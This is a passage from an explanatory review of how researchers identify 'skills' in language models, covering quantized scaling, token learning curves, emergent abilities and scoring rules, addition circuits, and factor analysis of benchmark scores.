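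"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" draws predictions from the hypothesis that go beyond single curves. If a model's score on a task improves steadily with scale, the quanta for that task should be far apart on the list. If the score jumps, the task should depend on one quantum or on several that are close together. Unless someone knows the quanta beforehand, this is no more testable than the classification of tokens. The paper also suggests forecasting when a model will acquire a skill by estimating how often the skill would help with predictions in the training text. This would be a much stricter test, because a researcher could count the relevant passages and name the model size at which the skill should appear before anyone trains the model, much as McCoy and colleagues counted cipher shifts before testing GPT-4.

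*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the hypothesis to derive a formula for the loss when developers run short of new text. Repeating text does not supply the rare skills missing from it, so the benefit of a larger model should depend on how much unique text is available. This useful prediction goes beyond the original theory, in which parameters and data limit the number of quanta independently. But because it is a prediction about the loss, its success would suggest that one quantity limits what models learn without showing that this quantity is a number of skills.

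### A larger test with individual tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, examined individual tokens in more than 100 training runs on real text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. To find out when a model learned a token, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its loss:

$$\ell(t) = \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(t-\tau)}}\right]$$

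Here $t$ is the point in training and $\Delta$ is the size of the drop. The token's learning time, $\tau$, is the middle of the drop. A larger $\lambda$ makes the drop more abrupt.

The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer later. When Wang and colleagues lined up the drops by their learning times, the shapes were very similar. They could use the learning times and a single average shape to reconstruct how fast the total loss fell. The same method worked when they replaced training steps with the amount of data or the size of the model. In the examples they show from three runs with different random starting points, the loss on the same token fell at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the drops were only noise.

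The fit assumes that each token has one main drop, so even a token that improves gradually gets a learning time, with a small $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the main drop and do not claim that it describes learning exactly. The reconstruction is also partly expected, because the total loss is the average of the token losses, and any curves that follow the individual tokens closely will average to roughly the right total. The more informative result is that one shared shape is enough, so differences in timing matter more than differences in shape.

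A further experiment, which could easily have failed, is better evidence that the learning times are useful. Wang and colleagues trained a model, estimated the learning times of a sample of tokens, and picked out texts with many tokens that the model learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then repeated this part of the training with more weight on those texts, and the loss on separate validation text fell 11 per cent faster. However, when they instead fitted smooth power laws to the losses on whole texts, the speed-up was about 12 per cent. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on assuming that models learn in steps.

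These results are also about tokens, not skills. Two tokens, such as a name in a legal document and a bracket in a computer program, may have the same learning time but nothing else in common.

### Finding quanta by clustering gradients

To find out which quanta a model has, Michaud and colleagues tried to group tokens by the way the model predicts them. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.1. If the model predicts a token badly, it may have no relevant quantum to find.
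2. For each token, calculate the gradient of the loss. This is a long list of numbers, one for each parameter included, that gives the effect of a tiny change in the parameter on the loss for that token.
3. Scale the lists to the same length and measure the angle between each pair. A small angle means that the same changes to the model would affect both predictions in similar proportions.
4. Use an algorithm called spectral clustering to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups, so that tokens with similar gradients tend to be together.
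5. Read the tokens in each group, with the text before them, and look for a common skill.

The reasoning is that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, changes to that module will affect both. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so Michaud and colleagues applied it to the smallest Pythia model. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying an earlier phrase, because such tokens were very common and the method grouped them poorly.

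Many of the 400 groups had a recognisable theme. Most groups consisted largely of predictions of the same token, usually for the same reason. One more abstract group contained predictions of the next number in various numbered sequences. In a model trained on short children's stories, the method found a group for the word "time" after "Once upon a", which is closer to a memorised phrase than to a skill in the usual sense.

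This method is less circular than defining a skill by a test score, because nobody has to choose the tasks beforehand and the gradients contain information about how the network makes a prediction as well as whether it is right. But the researchers chose the number of groups and named the skills after reading the results. The method also puts each token in only one group, although Michaud and colleagues think most tokens depend on several quanta. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* points out that researchers can identify quanta only afterwards, and that the results often don't match skills that people can interpret.

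The sizes of the groups provide a further check, because if the groups are quanta, plotting their sizes against their ranks on logarithmic scales should give a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$. Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08, based on the exponent of 0.083 from the Pythia models, and measured −1.24. They consider the two compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

This is weak support. On the artificial dataset, where the correct slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1. The expected slope for language is also uncertain. The theory concerns the loss above a minimum, but the exponent of 0.083 describes the whole average loss. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 leaves out the entropy of language and would give an expected slope of −1.34. The measured slope lies between the two predictions, so we can't tell from it which is right, or whether the groups are quanta at all.

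A more direct test would change the parameters that matter most for one token in a group. If the group reflects a real module, the model should get worse at predicting the other tokens in the group but still predict tokens outside it about as well as before.

### Sudden skills and scoring rules

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and it appears suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attribute many of these jumps to the way researchers score the answers, so a sudden jump may be weaker evidence for a discrete skill than it seems.

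Suppose the answer to an addition problem has ten tokens, and the model earns a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, it earns the point with probability $q^{10}$.

| Accuracy on each token | Share of complete answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

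As accuracy on each token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.11 to 0.60. The larger model has only become somewhat more accurate at each digit, but someone who saw only the scores might say that it had acquired the skill of adding long numbers. According to Quanta Magazine, Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models predicted progressively more of the digits correctly in such problems, so the improvement was gradual and predictable.

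The magazine also reports that other scientists did not think this fully explained away emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that had drawn attention to these jumps, had already tested three tasks using scoring rules that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This is not conclusive, because some of these rules are also demanding. BLEU, for instance, gives more credit when several consecutive words match the reference answer.

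Later evidence suggests that the scoring rule explains some jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and C-Eval, a similar set in Chinese, began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. The same happened with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

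A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists further tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also questions the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used for counting a result as emergent. The difference between the best and worst scores had to be 100 times the median difference between models of neighbouring sizes. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, this ratio would be only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

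Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both sides. They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. The models learned addition from examples with numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, because some models did well on the longer numbers and others did badly. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on which cluster each model fell into. Above a minimum size, the share of successful models rose gradually.

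The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so the scoring rule had not created them. They found something similar with MMLU. They took a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of it with random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times with different random values. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most models scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, the scores formed two clusters, and with more than 20 per cent, all the models scored about as well as guessing or better.

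These results give the quantization hypothesis some support, because a model seems either to have learned to add longer numbers or not. They fit less well with the idea that scale alone determines how far down the list a model gets, since models of the same size trained on the same data had different abilities. The MMLU result also shows how a skill can be misnamed. People usually read MMLU scores as a measure of knowledge, but the clusters differed mainly in skill at following the multiple-choice format. The models in the lower cluster scored below chance because they did not answer in that format.

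A sudden change in a model's output can also have a gradual cause. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models gradually developed useful internal features while their performance was still poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. Researchers therefore have to look inside a model to find out what it has learned and when.

### Addition inside a network

A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together carry out a computation people can understand. Researchers often look for circuits by ablation, which means removing or switching off a part and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. If the model can then no longer add but otherwise behaves normally, the part probably contributes to addition.

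*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), for example, describes language models that represent a number as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The position along the spring corresponds to the size of the number, and the position around it repeats at regular intervals. If it repeats every ten numbers, then 7, 17 and 27 are all at the same angle, which indicates their last digit. A model could find the last digit of 17 + 25 by turning seven tenths of a circle and then another five tenths. This makes one full turn and two tenths of another, which corresponds to 2, the last digit of 42.

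Removing the helix from a model's internal state at a given layer hurt its performance at addition about as much as removing the whole layer, so the helix seems necessary for addition.

On its own, evidence from switching off parts of a model can still lead to a circular explanation. Suppose researchers switch off each of 1,000 parts in turn and give the name "addition circuit" to the 20 parts whose removal lowers the addition score most. If they then say that the model can add because it has an addition circuit, they have defined the cause by its effect on the score. They have learned which parts the score depends on, but a model that had memorised the sums would also have such parts. And with so many parts to try, removing a few might lower the score on these particular problems by chance.

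To get independent evidence, the researchers have to say what the circuit does and use this to predict something other than a lower score. Suppose a model is answering 23 + 34, and a researcher replaces its internal representation of 23 with the one for 26. If the helix represents the first number, the answer should change from 57 to 60. Random damage would make the model fail but be very unlikely to produce 60.

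The study uses a test of this kind, called activation patching. The researchers replace the internal state for one number with a point calculated from the helix. To check that the helix was not just a flexible curve fitted to the data, they fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and tested it on the other 20 per cent. The helix still did better than a standard statistical summary of the internal states. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no useful effect. They also repeated the main patching experiment on two more models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B.

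This makes the explanation much better than one based on a score. It describes what the model represents, and its predictions for numbers outside the fit could have been wrong. It also breaks addition down into simpler operations, which is the kind of analysis Cummins asks for. The section "What would make a skill measure valid" covers the separate question of whether a cause inside the model also makes a test score a valid measure of a skill.

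The result still covers only part of what people might mean by skill with numbers. When the researchers tried the helix on other tasks, it was not enough, and they concluded that models represent numbers with additional structure. There is good evidence that the model represents numbers on a helix when it adds, but not that it has a number skill and that the helix is that skill.

### Skills without a clear location

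A skill is easiest to find inside a network if it has its own place there. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) tried to transfer particular skills from large general models to small specialised ones by pruning, or removing, the parts that those skills did not need. The skills often did not correspond neatly to separable parts, so the researchers investigated additional training that would move the wanted skills into such parts while the model unlearned the others.

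This is a problem for the idea of quanta as separate modules. If several skills share the same parts, switching off those parts will damage all of them, and researchers can't tell from the ablation which skill the parts belong to. If a skill is spread over the whole network, switching off any one part may have little effect, even though the model has the skill. If researchers first train a model to concentrate a skill in a few parts, finding it there is weak evidence of how the original model was organised.

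The study also found that skills can depend on one another. On an artificial task, networks sometimes had to train on a broad range of examples to learn a narrow skill, because learning the simpler skills in the broader data greatly sped up learning the harder one. In the original theory, the order in which a model learns quanta depends only on how often it would use each one, though Michaud and colleagues already suspected that it might be better to arrange quanta in a hierarchy. A model could then learn a rare skill early if it already had the prerequisites, or a common skill late if it lacked one. How often a skill would help in the training text would therefore not be enough to predict when a model will learn it.

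## Skills as factors in benchmark scores

Researchers usually search for circuits in one model and on one task at a time. They also apply factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human test scores, to the benchmark scores of many models at once. This method still identifies skills from results, because it infers latent variables from the scores, but it can reveal patterns that no single score contains.

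### From a table of scores to factors

Suppose that 100 models each take four tests: arithmetic, algebra, summarising an article, and answering questions about a passage. The results fill a table with 100 rows and four columns. The researcher first rescales each column so that a score of 0 is average and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. The next step is to calculate how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. A correlation of 1 means that the rescaled scores on two tests are identical, and 0 means that a model's score on one test is no guide to its score on the other. The result might be:

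| | Arithmetic | Algebra | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Algebra | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Questions | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

Factor analysis assumes that a few unobserved quantities, called factors, produce these correlations. With two factors, a model's score on test $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + e_j$$

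Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the amounts of each factor that the model has. The loadings $\lambda_{j1}$ and $\lambda_{j2}$ give the influence of each factor on the test, and $e_j$ is everything peculiar to that test, such as odd wording or luck. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between tests $j$ and $k$ is

$$\lambda_{j1}\lambda_{k1} + \lambda_{j2}\lambda_{k2}$$

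The researcher then looks for loadings that reproduce the table. Arithmetic and algebra can have loadings of (0.8, 0), and the two reading tests can have loadings of (0, 0.8). The formula then gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, which matches the table. The squared loadings of a test add up to its communality, the share of its variance that the factors account for. Here the communality of each test is 64 per cent, and the other 36 per cent of the variance is specific to that test.

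The researcher has to name each factor, because the calculation doesn't produce names. To do this, the researcher looks at the tests with the highest loadings on the factor and decides what they have in common. In this example, most people would call the factors "mathematics" and "reading".

### The same correlations with different skills

Another set of loadings fits the table equally well. If we picture each test as a point whose coordinates are its loadings, we can turn the axes by 45 degrees and read off new coordinates:

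| | Original loadings | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and algebra | (0.8, 0) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Summaries and questions | (0, 0.8) | (0.57, −0.57) |

Within each pair, the correlation is still 0.57² + 0.57², or 0.64 when the loadings aren't rounded. Between the pairs, it is 0.57² − 0.57², or 0. But the first factor now raises all four scores equally, so a researcher would probably call it general ability. The second raises the mathematics scores and lowers the reading scores, so it looks like a preference for numbers over words.

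The rotation also changes the description of each model. For example, a model might be two standard deviations above average in mathematics and average in reading. After the rotation, it is 1.41 standard deviations above average in both general ability and its leaning towards numbers. Its expected score on every test is the same under both descriptions.

This is true for any number of factors. If $\Lambda$ is the table of loadings and $Q$ is any rotation, then $(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$, so the correlations stay the same. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the loadings as identifiable only up to rotation.

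Researchers therefore choose a rotation by convention. A common one, varimax, favours solutions in which each factor has a few high loadings and many close to zero. It would produce "mathematics" and "reading" in the example. Oblimin favours similar solutions but also lets the factors correlate. These conventions make factors easier to name, but a language model's abilities may not be arranged in the way that is easiest to name.

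The number of factors also depends partly on the method researchers choose. In parallel analysis, a common method, they generate random tables the same size as the table of scores and keep only the factors that account for more variance than the corresponding factors in the random data. Other methods can give a different number of factors for the same scores.

### One skill, three skills or eight

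*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the published scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The tasks with the highest loadings on the language modelling factor measured next-word prediction directly.

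The sample of 29 language models was small for so many tasks, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model also fitted the correlations poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, and Kearns gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, and they found three similar factors with a second method that works better on small samples.

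*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started from a theory of human intelligence instead. It sorted 12 tests into four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular domains. The models came from a public leaderboard where many entries were slight variations of one another, and removing near-duplicates left 591 of 3,862.

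According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac could not get an acceptable fit with the four abilities. They ended up with a general factor that influenced all 12 tests and a narrower one for reading, writing and domain knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, compared with usually 40 to 50 per cent in people. They called it "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

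Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found only one factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
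|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general and 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlated with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so one could describe part of what they share as a general factor. The factors also depend on the choice of tests. Four of the 27 tasks measured grammar or next-word prediction, and scores on them were closely correlated. Without those tasks, the analysis would probably not have produced a language-modelling factor. A researcher can create a factor in the same way by adding several similar tests.

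Haznitrama and colleagues also show how a different kind of test can fall outside the general factor. They gave ten models image-based pattern puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test. The scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to be sure of this, but if it is right, one factor dominates partly because the standard benchmarks are similar to each other.

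A strong general factor makes it reasonable to summarise many benchmarks in one number. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single ability for each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The index is useful for following overall progress, but a higher score doesn't show how much a model has improved at mathematics or at summarising. Using a single number also doesn't require that models have a single ability.

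### Naming a factor

The names of factors seem more informative than the calculations behind them. Burnell and colleagues based their names on labels that the first author, a cognitive scientist, had given to the tasks. This made the naming less arbitrary, but some of the tasks fitted the names badly. These were some of the loadings on the "reasoning" factor:

| Task | Label given to the task | Loading on "reasoning" |
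|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | Domain knowledge | 1.03 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | Inductive reasoning | 1.01 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | Mathematical reasoning | 0.96 |
| CivilComments (detecting toxic comments) | Comprehension | 0.83 |
| LSAT (questions from a law school admission test) | Fluid reasoning | 0.46 |
| bAbI (simple deductions) | Deductive reasoning | 0.40 |
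| Dyck (completing sequences of brackets) | Deductive reasoning | 0.28 |

(Loadings can exceed 1 when factors are correlated.) Detecting toxic comments was a better indicator of "reasoning" than either of the deduction tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that models have to reason in the moment to avoid a biased or false answer, and that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning. This is possible, but they came up with it after seeing the loadings. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions, tended to have more of this factor, so someone else might have named it after that training.

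Instruction tuning provides some independent evidence that the factors differ, but little guidance on what to call them. It had a correlation of 0.44 with the reasoning factor and −0.50 with the language-modelling factor, and Burnell and colleagues had not used information about tuning to calculate either one.

Maimon and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, name each factor from short summaries of its highest-loading tasks. They report that different models and prompts produced consistent names, which reduces the influence of one person's opinion. But two language models can produce the same name because it sounds right for the tasks, even if it doesn't accurately describe what the tested models do.

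Maimon and colleagues call one of their factors "social and ethical judgment". Its highest loading is only 0.38, for CivilComments, so the factor accounts for about 14 per cent of the variance on that task. Its next highest loading is 0.33, for MMLU, a set of questions on many academic subjects. Another factor, called "faithful summarization and quantitative precision", has high loadings for a summarising task and a mathematics task. Maimon and colleagues acknowledge that the names are only interpretations and don't affect the calculations. They also do not claim to have found the one correct number of skills.

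Different studies can link the same benchmark to different skills. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a scene. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, it loaded on comprehension in Burnell and colleagues' analysis, and Maimon and colleagues' analysis places it under everyday language understanding. The skill used to explain a high HellaSwag score would therefore depend on which study the explanation was based on.

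Maimon and colleagues checked that their factors were stable. They repeated the analysis after leaving out 30 per cent of the models, and again after leaving out each task in turn, and the results changed very little. But before each comparison they rotated the new solution to match the original as closely as possible. The check is therefore evidence that the data consistently support much the same eight-dimensional pattern, but not that the eight chosen directions within it are the right ones.

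### Size, ancestry and training data

A general factor could be a single ability that a model uses on every test, but several other things would produce the same correlations.

Differences in model size can make scores on otherwise unrelated skills correlate. Suppose that summarising and algebra have nothing in common except that larger models are better at both, and that each score has a correlation of 0.8 with size. The two scores will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. A factor analysis that leaves out size will find a factor with loadings of 0.8, which the researcher may well call general ability.

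If all models learned Michaud and colleagues' quanta, which are separate skills, in the same order, they would differ only in how many they had learned. Every score would then depend on that one number, even though the models have thousands of skills and none of these skills is general.

Kearns tested how much of the correlation between scores is explained by model size, using results for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BBH, a collection of difficult tasks. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that he could predict from the number of parameters. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remained. The amount of training text, which he did not include, could explain some of the rest.

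In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance that the subtasks shared. Model size could explain just under half of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and that the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study is best explained the same way.

Kearns's own comparisons support a weaker conclusion. He proposes a "structured capabilities model", which, unlike the ordinary analysis, includes the number of parameters as an influence on the factors and uses transformed scores, in which differences near the top and bottom of the scale count for more. Leaving aside the allowance for guessing, an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent counts more than six times as much as one from 50 to 59.

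In this model, the dominant factor was gone, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. When Kearns analysed the transformed scores without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the change of scale seems to have removed the dominant factor. The new factors were also still related to size. These results count against the claim that the dominant factor only reflected size. They count at least as much against the claim that it was a real general ability, since changing the scale of the test scores should not make an ability disappear.

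A factor in benchmark scores can reflect both a model's size and its ability. More parameters might improve one general ability that helps on every test, or they might improve many unrelated abilities separately. Either would produce a factor that rises with size.

Another difficulty is that many models on a leaderboard are related, because developers often adapt the same few existing models. Suppose that half of 600 models are adapted from model A and half from model B, and that the difference between A and B accounts for 80 per cent of the variance on each of two unrelated tests. The scores on the two tests will have a correlation of 0.8 if A happened to be better at both, and −0.8 if A was better at only one. For estimating how the tests are related, the 600 models are therefore closer to a sample of two.

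Training data can have a similar effect even among unrelated models. A developer whose text is better filtered, or happens to contain the answers to several benchmarks, will get higher scores on many tests. Kearns also warns that companies may release only the models that did well in their internal tests, so published models are not a random sample. Human test-takers can also share schools and families, but they are not slightly modified copies of one another.

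### Thomson's dice

Test scores can be correlated without sharing a single cause, such as model size. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a general factor of human intelligence from the pattern of correlations between tests. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to create artificial test scores with the same kind of pattern, although no single factor was common to all of them.

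Three dice are enough to see how this can happen. For each imaginary person, throw a red, a blue and a green die, and calculate three test scores:

- Test 1 is red plus blue.
- Test 2 is blue plus green.
- Test 3 is green plus red.

Any two tests share one of their two dice, so their correlation is 0.5. A single factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces all three correlations perfectly, since 0.71² is about 0.5. But no die contributes to all three tests, and the dice don't influence each other.

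Thomson later developed this into a theory in which each test draws on a random sample from a large pool of small mental processes. Suppose that there are $N$ independent processes, that each person has half of them on average, and that a test score is the number of relevant processes that the person has. If test $j$ uses a share $p_j$ of the pool and test $k$ a share $p_k$, they have about $p_j p_k N$ processes in common. The correlation between them is

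$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j p_k N}{\sqrt{p_j N}\,\sqrt{p_k N}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

A single factor with loadings of $\sqrt{p_j}$ and $\sqrt{p_k}$ would give the same correlation. Two tests that each use 60 per cent of the processes have a correlation of 0.6 and loadings of 0.77, similar to the lower loadings in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis. The analysis of 156 models is therefore compatible with a large number of small processes, if each benchmark uses more than half of them.

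Whether benchmarks overlap this much is an open question. They might, because almost any benchmark requires a model to parse English, keep track of the question and give an answer in the required format. Thomson's argument shows that a general ability isn't needed to explain the correlations, but it doesn't rule one out.

In Thomson's theory, the factor roughly corresponds to the total number of processes a person has. This total is real and useful for predicting scores, but it isn't a further process that helps with the tests. Treating such a summary as a thing in its own right is often called reification, and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it his main charge against theories of general intelligence in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). People can make the same mistake about language models by saying that a model did well "because it has a lot of the general factor". This treats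 the factor as a part of the model, but people have only observed that models with high scores on some tests tend to have high scores on others.

### Predicting scores on held-out tasks

Defenders of factors can reply that a factor that merely restated scores would not help predict results on new tests. If a researcher calculates a "reasoning" factor without using GSM8K scores and can still predict those scores from it, the charge of circularity is much less convincing.

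According to Kearns, Ruan and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with what they call observational scaling laws. Instead of a model's size or training, they used the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to calculate three "capabilities" for each model, and predicted its score on another task from these:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \beta_3 s_3 + \alpha)}}$$

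Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the capabilities. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and the $\beta$s for each task using only weaker models, then predicted how stronger models would do. Their predictions were better than those based on size or computation alone, and included some tasks on which abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly.

The three capabilities came from principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. The method doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each, so a benchmark with an unusual answer format can affect a model's supposed capabilities. The three components captured 96.7 per cent of the variance, with about 80 per cent in the first.

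Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, wanted to predict the scores of a large model before anyone trains it. They assume that each skill rises with the number of parameters $s$ and training tokens $t$:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s \log t$$

The number $\theta_{ik}$ is the amount of skill $k$ in a model from family $i$, such as Meta's Llama 3. The $\beta$s are the same for all families, and only $\alpha_{ik}$, the family's efficiency at turning resources into the skill, differs. Results from one smaller model are enough to estimate $\alpha_{ik}$. For example, suppose that in other families, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds 1.2 to a reasoning skill. If a new family's 8-billion model has a skill of −0.2, its 70-billion model should have a skill of 1.0. On a benchmark that depends only on this skill, with no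 allowance for guessing, the expected score rises from 45 to 73 per cent.

Using skills leaves less to estimate for a new family of models. With 12 benchmarks, a family would need 12 efficiencies without skills, one for each benchmark, but only three if the benchmarks are explained by three skills. When Maia Polo and colleagues left out families of models and predicted their scores, the average errors were similar to or lower than those of a comparison method based on model size and training tokens.

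Maimon and colleagues left out one task at a time, tested 12 models on it, and used their eight factors to predict the other models' scores on that task. For tasks that resembled others in the set, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.85. Predictions were less accurate for unusual tasks such as bAbI and for newer models. When the factors were calculated from 48 earlier models, the average error was 0.10 for those models but between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Maimon and colleagues infer that newer models have moved within the same set of skills and not acquired new ones, but an error three or four times as large hardly seems to support this.

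Kearns ran a stricter comparison on the BBH subtasks. For each of the 19 subtasks, he calculated capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the held-out subtask to estimate how it depends on the capabilities, and predicted the top 20 per cent. The errors are on his transformed scale:

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Factors from Kearns's model, with size included | 1.156 |
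| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters only | 3.561 |

Both methods that use other test scores did much better than size alone. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about a model that its size does not, and it counts against the view that the factors only reflect size.

The comparison between the top two rows is less conclusive. Kearns's model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in the averages was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.637). About 70 per cent of that difference comes from one subtask, which involves working out when someone could have done something, given a schedule of their day. Without that subtask, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.99. Kearns presents his model as the better predictor, and it may turn out to be, but these results don't establish that.

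The held-out subtasks were also not very different from the others. They all came from one benchmark and used multiple-choice questions. Kearns's model had its smallest error on a subtask about a table of penguins. Scores on that subtask had a correlation of 0.93 with scores on another subtask in the set, about coloured objects, and both involve looking up attributes in a list. Errors were much larger on subtasks that were less like the rest. The predictions therefore show that the factors can predict scores on similar tests, but not that a "reasoning" factor calculated from multiple-choice puzzles would predict how well a model checks a contract.

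### Successful predictions and their causes

Rotating the factors does not change the predictions made from them. Suppose a held-out test of mathematical word problems has loadings of 0.5 on "mathematics" and 0.5 on "reading". The model from the earlier example has 2 in mathematics and 0 in reading, so its expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the test has loadings of 0.71 on "general ability" and 0 on the leaning towards numbers, and the model has 1.41 of each. Its expected score is still 0.71 × 1.41 + 0 × 1.41 = 1.

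In the first description, word problems require two skills, and the model succeeds because its strength in one makes up for being average at the other. In the second, they require only general ability, which the model has. A perfect prediction would support both descriptions equally. It would be evidence that two numbers per model are enough to predict these scores, which researchers could learn only by testing. They still would not know which two skills the model has, or whether the numbers represent skills at all.

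Prediction also cannot distinguish a general ability from other explanations of the scores. If larger models are better at everything, or a group of related models inherited good results from one ancestor, high scores on old tests will predict high scores on new ones. The same is true in Thomson's theory, because someone who has many of the processes needed for one test probably has many of those needed for the next. Kearns therefore says his analysis gives no rigorous basis for claiming that capabilities cause benchmark scores.

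Researchers could learn more by changing models than by comparing existing ones. They might train several models further on arithmetic alone and then repeat all the other tests. If the training strengthens a single general ability, the other scores should rise roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor. If arithmetic overlaps with only some of the other tests, only those scores should rise, even if the remaining tests have equally high loadings. A rise in the arithmetic score alone would be harder to interpret, because the training might have improved only skills specific to arithmetic and left the general ability unchanged. Kearns suggests a more direct experiment, in which researchers intervene on the circuits linked to a capability and measure how the scores change.

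## Skill lists fixed before the results

Researchers can name a statistical factor only after they see which test scores correlate. They can instead list and define skills before testing a model. "Metaphor" on such a list has its textbook meaning whatever the model scores, so the results don't define the skill. But the listed skills may overlap, the choice of skills may favour a certain result, and researchers often use another language model to judge whether a text shows a skill.

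### A test made of random combinations

The Skill-Mix test grew out of Arora and Goyal's theory of skill graphs. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) took 101 language skills from Wikipedia and from textbooks on subjects such as logic and rhetoric, and chose 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing, duelling and beekeeping. For each item, they draw $k$ skills and one topic at random and ask a model for a short text on the topic that illustrates all the skills in at most $k-1$ sentences. The prompt gives a definition and an example of each skill, and the model can revise its first answer.

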